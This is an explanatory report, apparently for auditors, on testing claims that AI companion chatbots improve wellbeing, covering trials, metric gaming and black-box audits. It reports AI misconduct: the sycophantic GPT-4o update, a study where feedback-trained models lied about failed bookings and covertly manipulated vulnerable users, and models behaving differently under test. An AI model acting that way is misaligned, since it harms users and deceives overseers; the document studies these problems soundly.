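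Zhao and colleagues used statistical models that assume the missing people resemble those who stayed and had given similar answers. Fréget and colleagues planned a stricter check, which drops people from the group with the higher completion rate until the two rates match. In the ChatGPT trial, that would mean running the analysis twice without about one in seven of the two-week abstainers who finished, leaving out the loneliest the first time and the least lonely the second. An auditor could be more confident in the result if it held up both times.

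Randomisation also supports conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to nine combinations of text or voice and conversation topic, and asked them all to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. An early version of the paper reported small differences between the conditions, with voice users ending up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users. In the revised version, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. Since every participant used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less lonely.

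Heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, and this result drew the most concern. But participants chose how long to chat, from about one minute a day to almost 28, so this result has the same weakness as the Stanford survey, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

### What the trials have found

The Flourish app combines an AI coach called Sunnie with short exercises, many of which encourage social contact, such as giving someone a compliment. Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive mood than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations, and their loneliness had fallen faster. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

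This result is respectable but fragile. For loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 3% to 5% of the time if the app did nothing. When researchers test this many outcomes, one or two may well fall below the usual 5% threshold by luck. Two of the authors work for the company and sit on its board, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and owns shares, though the authors without a stake handled recruitment and data collection.

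The waiting list is the bigger limitation. Students with the app knew they were getting something meant to help, so they may have felt supported or wanted to give encouraging answers. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The 2025 trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot built on a large language model, also used a waiting list, so the same doubt applies.

The comparison group in the French trial also got nothing new, yet the people Fréget and colleagues asked to chat with AI reported more loneliness and lower life satisfaction, and ate more dinners alone. Doing something new every day for researchers therefore doesn't guarantee better scores. But these people chose their own general AI tools, and the researchers had not designed the conversations to help them. The trial is better evidence about talking to AI in general than about a purpose-built app.

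Other researchers have given the comparison group something to do. At the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either chatting daily with a chatbot built to be a caring friend, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and about 2% in each of the other two.

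Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling, so a claim about mood immediately after a chat would have had more support than a claim about loneliness. The comparison with a fellow student was also a little uneven. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

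In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day using Replika or playing word games. After 21 days, they found no significant overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. This result doesn't support Replika's claim that people become "more social", and the company can hardly say that research has established it. But it doesn't refute the claim either, because a trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

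Julian De Freitas and colleagues got much better results in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. They also tested different versions of the chatbot. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a deliberately useless bot had no effect, a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. This is good evidence that something about the conversation mattered, since people in all three groups were talking to a bot. But the main relief came right after a 15-minute chat. In a further study, people who chatted with the bot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely, though a week is still a short time.

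A larger trial tested whether warmth keeps helping (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of one language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more during conversations, but this benefit faded over the month. People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth session.

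After the month, the estimated difference in emotional health between people with the warm and cold versions was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This estimate is precise enough to suggest that any benefit to emotional health from warmth was probably tiny, whereas the small Replika trial couldn't support a negative finding. Kirk and colleagues also compared these participants with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, but they didn't randomise that comparison, so it can't show what effect a month with the chatbot had.

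### What each comparison lets a company claim

A positive result supports a different sentence depending on what the other group received.

| The other group gets | A positive result supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting list, or life as usual | "People we offered the app did better than people we didn't" | Whether attention, hope or any other daily task would have worked as well |
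| A journal or word games | "The app helped more than a simple daily task" | Whether a person would have helped more |
| A stranger to text | "The app helped more than texting a stranger" | How it compares with a friend |
| Another version of the chatbot | "This design works better than that one" | Whether either version is better than no chatbot |
| The product, while the test group gives it up | "Current users would be worse off without it", if the people who give it up do worse | What happens to new users |

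Companies may prefer the weaker claim that an app is "as good as" talking to a person. To support it, a company would have to say in advance how much worse the app could be and still count as equal, perhaps 0.1 standard deviations, and then show that the real gap is very likely smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because small trials often miss sizable differences.

Chatbots generally look better against a waiting list than against an active alternative. Flourish beat its waiting list, while Sam did no better than a journal and Replika did no better than word games. The French trial and De Freitas's experiments are exceptions, in opposite directions. The products also differ, and the fact that Flourish sends students out to talk to people may matter more than the choice of comparator. A company could test this by comparing the same app with both a waiting list and a journal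 in one trial. If the app beat only the waiting list, the company could still say that offering the app helped, but not that the AI was the reason.

### Holdout groups and encouragement

A company can run a randomised trial on its own users, without recruiting strangers, by keeping a holdout group of randomly chosen users who don't get a product or feature that everyone else gets. To test its break reminders, for instance, OpenAI could switch them off for a random 1% of accounts for six months. It would then send the same short wellbeing survey to the holdout group and a random sample of other users, and compare the answers according to the group each user was first assigned to. Both groups would go about their lives as usual, so the result would be more realistic than one from a paid study with daily tasks.

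The survey is essential because logs alone would show only whether the reminders changed how long people used ChatGPT. But the survey also brings back the dropout problem if, for example, annoyed users answer less often. And the result would apply only to the reminders, not to the much larger question of whether ChatGPT helps people thrive. Withholding the whole product from a comparison group is hard once it is on the market, because people can use a competitor's chatbot. Some features shouldn't have a holdout group at all, such as alerts to parents when their child is in crisis, since few parents would agree to a random chance of receiving no alert.

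When a company can't withhold the product, it can randomise an invitation to use it. Suppose an insurer emails a random half of its policyholders an offer of a free wellness app. Of those who get the email, 25% start using the app, while 5% of the others find it on their own and use it. The email therefore led an extra 20% of recipients to use the app. If the emailed half ends up 0.02 standard deviations less lonely on average, and the email affected loneliness only through the app, then that 20% must account for the whole difference. Dividing 0.02 by 0.20 shows that the app made them 0.1 standard deviations less lonely on average.

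Researchers call this an encouragement design. The division works only if the invitation itself has no effect on wellbeing and doesn't put anyone off the app. A warm email from an insurer might cheer people up slightly, and the difference being measured is so small that even a slight effect would distort the result. The result also applies only to people whom an invitation can persuade, who may benefit less than people desperate enough to find the app themselves.

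The French trial worked partly this way. Its registry entry, Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes the treatment group as "nudged" to have daily conversations, while the comparison group remained free to use AI. The reported effects are therefore those of being asked to chat. Estimating the effect of the conversations themselves would require the extra division, using participants' own counts of their days of use.

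### When nobody has randomised anything

An auditor who has only records of what people did can run a quasi-experiment, which means looking in those records for a comparison group that can stand in for a randomised one. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with public Reddit posts.

Researchers identified 3,451 Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. For comparison, they collected posts by 13,016 people from forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and by 17,191 people from forums about films and cute animals. They then used propensity score matching: they estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user given their earlier behaviour, and compared people with similar likelihoods. Finally, they subtracted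 the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users, which is called difference-in-differences. If language about loneliness rose by five units among Replika users and by two among similar people, the estimated effect would be three.

Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The method assumes that without Replika, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful, because an event that led people to Replika may also have changed what they wrote. A man whose wife dies may install the app and write about grief in the same month, and matching him with a non-user on last year's posts won't account for her death. People may also have used the app long before their first post in a Replika forum.

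Quasi-experiments are more convincing when an outsider's decision determines who gets the product. If a school app reached some districts a year before others because of a contract delay, an auditor could compare changes in student wellbeing between the early and late districts. The auditor should first check that wellbeing had been following similar trends in both groups before the app arrived. An audit that relied only on the Reddit method would give a company a reason to investigate further, but would be a poor basis for claiming that the product improves or harms wellbeing.

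### How small the effects are, and how many users a trial needs

Researchers can also estimate a product's effect by taking it away. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in a study published in 2020, and a larger study later covered both Facebook and Instagram. Zhao and colleagues summarise this work as showing that leaving social media can increase offline social activity and improve wellbeing. Their own experiment applies the method to AI, and its result suggests roughly how large an effect an auditor should expect.

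The 625 participants were established ChatGPT users who mostly used it for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services during their break from AI. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day. Participants also met more people in person, and some reported asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. Mood and general psychological wellbeing didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again.

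An effect of 0.10 is half of what psychologists conventionally call small, and it is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, and a significant estimate much smaller than that is more likely than usual to be too high. Everyone in the trial had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample may exclude the people who rely on ChatGPT most. Still, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction from a company's claim that its assistant reduces loneliness.

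An auditor can calculate how many people a trial needs before it starts. With *n* people in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups (its standard error) is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. A result counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives:

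> people per group ≈ 2 × 2.80² / effect² ≈ 15.7 / effect²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570. By the same calculation, the Replika trial, with roughly 90 people per group, could reliably detect only effects above 0.4. Fréget and colleagues planned to have 4,000 people per group after dropout, enough to detect an effect of 0.06.

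Researchers can recruit fewer people if they adjust for each person's starting score. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, the trial needs 36% as many people, or about 565 per group for an effect of 0.1. Surveying people repeatedly also helps, which is partly why the ChatGPT deactivation trial could detect a difference that small.

Encouragement designs require far more people. If an invitation moves only 20% of people to use the product, an effect of 0.1 on those people becomes a difference of 0.02 between the groups. Detecting an effect five times smaller takes 25 times as many people, or about 39,200 per group. OpenAI would have to survey fewer than one in 10,000 of its weekly users, while a school app with 100,000 students would have to survey most of them. Large companies have little excuse for lacking good evidence, but small ones may do better with an ordinary trial that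 gives people the app directly.

### Short trials, different users and changing models

None of the randomised trials above lasted longer than six weeks, although people may use a companion app for years. A longer trial could find more benefit or less. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of warm chatbots faded over a month, while people's sadness at ending conversations grew. In the deactivation trial, people who had given up AI reported feeling more competent and autonomous only at the follow-up two weeks later. A six-week trial therefore supports claims only about the first six weeks. A company that wants to advertise lasting friendship should continue the comparison for at least a year, though this is difficult if the comparison group is on a waiting list, because people get tired of waiting.

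Some users may also fare very differently from the average. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect of Replika, but participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their relationships. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. In the British trial, 23% of participants liked the AI less over time but wanted it more. Giving people a warm chatbot rather than a cold one led to about one additional case of this for every 23 people.

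UBC News quotes Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, as saying that chatbots might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. That is plausible, and a company could test it. But detecting a difference of 0.1 in the product's effect between two equally large groups of users takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.1. The trial would need nearly 6,300 people with the product and as many without it. Smaller trials will keep producing interesting but unreliable subgroup results, and an auditor should accept only results for subgroups the company named in advance.

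The product may also change before anyone publishes the results. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and the Flourish trial took place in 2024. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, and the average rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Changes like this can affect users' lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks with an AI that readily agreed with them, people were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. When offered a choice, most people preferred this kind of AI because it made them feel understood. An update that makes a chatbot more agreeable could therefore please users even as it invalidates the results of an earlier trial.

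An audit opinion on an outcome claim should at least name the model version and the trial dates. To test a feature, a company could keep a small holdout group through successive updates, survey it every few months, and rotate its members so that nobody goes without a useful feature for years. The company could then report the current version's effect, although each new estimate would need enough users to detect an effect of 0.1 or less.

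## Which measurements can a company game?

Large trials are expensive and take months, so companies mostly judge their products by numbers they already collect, such as return visits, ratings and survey scores. An auditor will usually see these numbers first. A company can game any of them by improving the number without improving what it is meant to measure.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording it and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular, both in the 1990s.

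Thumbs-up ratings show how the law works. Before anyone trains a chatbot to earn them, most probably follow useful answers, so they are a fair sign of usefulness. Once engineers train the chatbot to get more of them, it can earn them with useful answers or flattery, and flattery may be easier.

Some gaming is deliberate. English hospitals once had a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. According to ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that managers brought in extra staff while performance was being measured, kept patients waiting in ambulances until someone could see them within the four-hour target, and put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

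A company can get a similar result without trying to cheat. Suppose its engineers test several versions of a chatbot every week and keep the one with the best survey score. After a year, the chatbot may be very good at getting high survey scores even if users are no better off. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways a measure can fail, only one of which involves someone trying to cheat. In the other three, the highest scores partly reflect the gap between the measure and the goal, the link between the two breaks down at extremes, or the two moved together without one causing the other. In the last case, for example, happy users may have shorter conversations, but cutting conversations short won't make users happy.

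El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. If very large gaps are common enough, the highest-scoring options will tend to be those where the measure is most wrong.

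An auditor who looks only for dishonesty will miss drift, because the company's staff believe their numbers. The auditor doesn't have to work out anyone's motives, since it is usually enough to compare the company's number with a second measure that the company has not been trying to improve.

### Time spent and return visits

Server logs are accurate, but the company decides what to count. It can choose how many minutes of inactivity end a session, or whether tapping a notification counts as a visit. A companion app that sends everyone a message at 8 p.m. will probably see more daily visits, even if it is no more useful than before.

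Averages also change when the mix of users changes. Suppose 90 people use an app for 10 minutes a day and 10 people use it for two hours, so the average is 21 minutes. If 100 new users join and spend five minutes a day on it, the average falls to 13. The company can report that average daily use is down by more than a third, although the ten heavy users still spend two hours a day on the app. An auditor can catch this by following the same people over time.

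It is also unclear whether more use or less use is a good sign. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, but its August 2025 post also states that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". Both ideas are reasonable, but a company that welcomes both shorter sessions and more frequent visits can interpret almost any pattern of use as good, so an auditor should make it state in advance which changes would count as bad. The auditor could also ask users whether they use the product more than they would like, and have the company switch off notifications for a random group to see how many people return unprompted.

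Return visits can even make a safer product look worse. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating. According to Khaleej Times, the head of ChatGPT told employees in his "Code Orange" message that October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. When OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold (Fortune, 2026). About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. Their return visits can't show whether GPT-4o was helping them or they had become dependent on it.

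### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already learned how badly user approval can mislead. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

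OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it and, Khaleej Times reports, were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched because of the positive signals from users.

People complained as soon as the update reached everyone. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later called the launch "the wrong call". It went back to a version from March, which chief executive Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic.

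This looks like drift, since OpenAI wanted a model that users liked and its measures showed that it had one. Its own testers had warned the company, though, and it gave more weight to the numbers. It has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns, even when the numbers look good.

The episode doesn't show that users who liked the update were worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sycophancy more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

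In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Across all three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a critical one.

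The comparison chatbot was critical rather than neutral, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody knows who was right in the 800 real conflicts, so refusing to apologise may sometimes have been reasonable. But in the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in conflicts where most people thought their side was wrong, and the effects were larger. So people can prefer a chatbot that makes their judgment worse, at least over a single conversation. Low ratings don't guarantee safety either. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, people rated the supposed AI lower but were just as influenced by it.

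Training on ratings could have much worse results. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to lie and say it had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear it. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

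Those users were easy to identify, because the researchers had given them descriptions that implied they were gullible or overdependent. Vulnerable people may be harder to identify among real users. But if a model learned to target a small group, a company's average ratings would still look excellent, so an auditor should examine results for vulnerable users separately.

The auditor can also test for flattery by describing the same quarrel to the chatbot twice, once from each person's side. If the chatbot tells both people they are right, some of its ratings probably come from agreeing with users. Asking users to rate conversations again later would catch some regrets, but not the problems that users never notice. OpenAI researchers found some of these problems by having AI models review conversations.

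### In-app surveys

A survey inside the app seems better than a thumbs-up because it can ask about users' lives and not just one reply, but the company decides when to ask, and the timing can affect the answer. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants talked to an AI every other day and answered questions after each session. Compared with people given a neutral AI, those given a sycophantic one consistently felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

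That difference is only 0.20 standard deviations, on a measure the researchers had listed as exploratory. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time with other people, so measuring social contact would not have revealed the problem. Still, a company that surveyed users only at the end of each chat would have had good reason to release the sycophantic version.

Dropout can distort average changes as well as satisfaction figures. Suppose 1,000 people start using a wellness app. Over three months, half of them gain five points on a wellbeing scale and half lose five, so the average change is zero. If 300 of the people who got worse delete the app before the survey appears, the company surveys the remaining 700:

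> (500 × 5 − 200 × 5) / 700 = +2.1 points

The company can advertise an average gain even though the app did nothing for the average user. It could raise that number further by moving the survey to a later month, when more unhappy users have left. It could also inflate the number by accident, for instance if it delayed the survey to avoid bothering new users.

An auditor should draw the sample from everyone who signed up, contact people outside the app on a date fixed in advance, and publish the response rate. If people who left the app don't answer, the auditor can calculate how much their missing answers could change the result. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users answer and report an average gain of about 2.1 points. If each of the other 300 could have risen or fallen by up to 20 points, the average change for all 1,000 could be anywhere from −4.5 to +7.5, so the survey can't show whether users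 got better or worse. Even if all 1,000 answered, the auditor would need a comparison group to prove that the app caused any change.

### Rates of distressed conversations

Companies can also use a classifier, software that sorts text into categories, to look for signs of trouble in conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known figures of this kind.

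| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

Of the 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. Some people appear in more than one row.

To produce the figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and had outside clinicians review its definitions. Its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations, according to Khaleej Times. OpenAI calls the results initial estimates that may change materially. It also explains that detecting a useful share of real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. But in the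 post, OpenAI doesn't say how many real cases its system misses or how many false alarms it raises, and the reported rate depends heavily on both.

Suppose 0.15% of users really are in distress, and the classifier catches 80% of them. Its specificity, the share of unaffected users it correctly leaves alone, is 99.9%. The reported rate is the real cases it catches plus the false alarms:

> 0.15% × 0.80 + 99.85% × 0.001 = 0.12% + 0.10% = 0.22%

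Now suppose the company improves the classifier's specificity to 99.95%. False alarms fall by half, from about 0.10% to 0.05% of users, and the reported rate falls by about 23%, to 0.17%, with no change in how anyone feels. The engineers did nothing wrong by improving the classifier, but a marketing department could announce that signs of distress had fallen by almost a quarter.

The simplest check is to run the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations. An auditor can also have clinicians review a random sample of flagged users. In this example, about 55% of the users flagged by the first classifier would be real cases, compared with about 71% for the second. A few hundred reviews would be enough to detect the difference. Measuring specificity directly is much harder because, among 10,000 unaffected users, the first classifier would raise about ten false alarms and the second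 about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditor would also need to sample unflagged conversations to find the cases the classifier missed.

Even with a perfect classifier, the company could still choose which signs of distress to count and over what period. The weekly figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning covers only explicit signs, and including implicit ones could raise it. If the same people were in distress every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15%, but if they were different people each week, it would approach 8%. The rate can also fall because distressed users have left, or because changes in the chatbot's responses have made people less willing to confide in it.

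OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with these because its methods will keep changing, so an auditor couldn't verify a claimed improvement from the published figures alone. To make that possible, the company would have to keep the old classifier and report figures from both the old and new methods whenever it made a change.

### Expert grading of replies

Having clinicians grade a chatbot's replies avoids relying on ratings from users who enjoy flattery. For its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. They found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations involving severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer in those involving suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance.

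The clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced two months before the update, so some of the improvement may have come from that earlier change. OpenAI's automated tests compared the updated GPT-5 with the August version and found much larger gains for emotional reliance, with compliant replies rising from 50% to 97%. Because the baselines differ, we can't tell from these figures how far the clinicians would have agreed with the automated graders.

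A company also chooses the conversations, the graders and the instructions. Clinicians in OpenAI's network both wrote ideal replies for the company and rated its models' replies. That is a sensible way to build a product, but graders who helped define a good answer may favour a model that has learned their style. An auditor would want graders who had no part in development and don't know which model wrote each reply. The auditor would also pick the conversations at random from real use.

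Even independent experts disagree about some replies. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how many replies were acceptable. Two graders who each approved a random 80% of replies without reading them would agree 68% of the time. An auditor should therefore report how far agreement exceeds chance, and be wary of small differences between models.

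Grading replies one at a time can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told the New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI responded that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Graders would have to read whole conversations to check that claim. This takes far longer than grading single replies, so the sample would probably be smaller.

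### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases used to compare models. If the cases are public, a company can train its model on them, either deliberately or because copies end up in its training data. If they are private, outsiders can't tell what the score means. For example, OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" from challenging real conversations, but the software developer and blogger Simon Willison complained that it gave "vanishingly little detail" about what they test beyond the names of the categories (Willison, 2025).

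The way a company selects test cases can also raise scores substantially, even when the model hasn't improved. On the mental health test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score rose from 0.273 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.926 for the October version. OpenAI says it built the test around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two equally good models each handle 80% of conversations well, and one model's failures don't predict the other's. If a company builds a test entirely from the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores about 80%.

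This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory replies to similar conversations fell by 65% in real use. But the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much better ChatGPT became for its users. An auditor should use cases chosen without regard to how either model had performed, and keep them secret until after the test.

Passing a benchmark doesn't rule out problems it wasn't designed to find. The manipulative models trained by Williams and colleagues often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, the models did better on safety tests but remained nearly as manipulative. A model may also behave differently when it recognises it is being tested, so an auditor should compare its test results with its behaviour in real conversations.

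Tests that adapt to the model's replies are harder to memorise. In August 2026, OpenAI reported on mental health tests in which a simulated user tries to provoke bad replies. Because each conversation depends on what the model says, the company can't simply train on an answer key. It can still train on the same kind of simulated user, so an auditor would do better to build a new one.

### Trials with outcomes chosen afterwards

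Randomised trials are much harder to game than ratings, but only if the company commits to its outcomes in advance. If a wellness app has no effect and the company tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference, and a 40% chance that at least one will favour the app. If that outcome is sleep, the company can advertise better sleep and never mention the other 19. Real outcomes such as mood and loneliness are related, which lowers these chances, but the company can raise them again by searching through age groups and time points.

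A company can also run several trials and publish only a favourable one. If it runs ten trials of a useless feature, with one outcome each, there is a 22% chance that at least one will significantly favour the feature. Stopping a trial early can also produce false positives. A company that checks its results at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as they are significant, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

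An auditor can compare the published result with the main outcome and end date in a plan that the company registered before the trial. The auditor also needs a list of every trial the company started. The list may be long, because large companies constantly run small experiments on their users, and some of these may have had no written plan. A result from an experiment without a written plan could justify a new trial, but it shouldn't support a claim in an advertisement.

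### Which measures are easiest to game

The ranking below runs from easiest to hardest to game and is a matter of judgment. In-app surveys and classifier rates come first because a company can change them without changing the product, and outsiders would struggle to notice. To shift ratings or usage, a company generally has to change the product or its notifications. Trials come last because they are expensive to repeat, and a registered plan makes switched outcomes easy to spot.

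| Rank | Measure | How a company can bend it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In-app surveys | Ask after pleasant chats, or once unhappy users have left | Survey a random sample of everyone who signed up, on a fixed date |
| 2 | Rates of distressed conversations | Change the classifier, the definition or the period | Run old and new classifiers on the same conversations, and have clinicians check a sample |
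| 3 | Thumbs-up ratings | Train the model to flatter | Describe a quarrel from both sides, and ask for ratings again later |
| 4 | Time spent and return visits | Send notifications, redefine a visit or add light users | Fix definitions in advance and follow the same users |
| 5 | Benchmarks | Train on the cases, or build the test from an old model's failures | Use secret, newly written cases and compare with real conversations |
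| 6 | Expert grading | Choose easy conversations, friendly graders or a weak comparison | Use random conversations and independent graders who don't know which model replied |
| 7 | Trials with outcomes chosen afterwards | Report only the favourable outcomes, subgroups or trials | Require a registered plan and a list of every trial started |

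## What can outsiders learn by testing the product themselves?

Auditors can test a chatbot without the company's data or permission. Anyone can open an account, pose as a lonely teenager or a man in a manic episode, and record what the chatbot does. Testers who work this way have black-box access, which means they can send messages and read replies but can't see the company's logs, internal targets or other users' conversations.

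### How a black-box audit works

A tester first decides whether to test the model or the whole product. Commbox's *Fake friend* summarises a study whose researchers sent ChatGPT prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse through its API, the channel software developers use. They judged 638 of 1,200 replies harmful. This kind of test can't show whether a parental alert works, because alerts are tied to user accounts. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how researchers test the whole product. They set up accounts as teenagers, leave the product's age protections on, and adopt personas that range from curious to vulnerable to provocative.

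Test conversations can be scripted or adaptive. With a script, every product gets the same prompts, so the tester can compare products or repeat the test after an update. In an adaptive conversation, the tester responds to what the chatbot says, as a real user would, but each conversation is different. People or AI models then grade the chatbot's replies against written criteria.

Because replies vary, testers also have to repeat their tests. If a chatbot mishandles 5% of conversations with suicidal users, a tester who runs 20 such conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no failures. A tester needs 59 conversations without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. Even then, the conclusion applies only to conversations like the ones in the test.

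*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* uses AI models for nearly all of this work. One model plays the user, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third grades the replies. The paper combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, emotional dependence or help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation lasted at most ten exchanges and ended early if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed.

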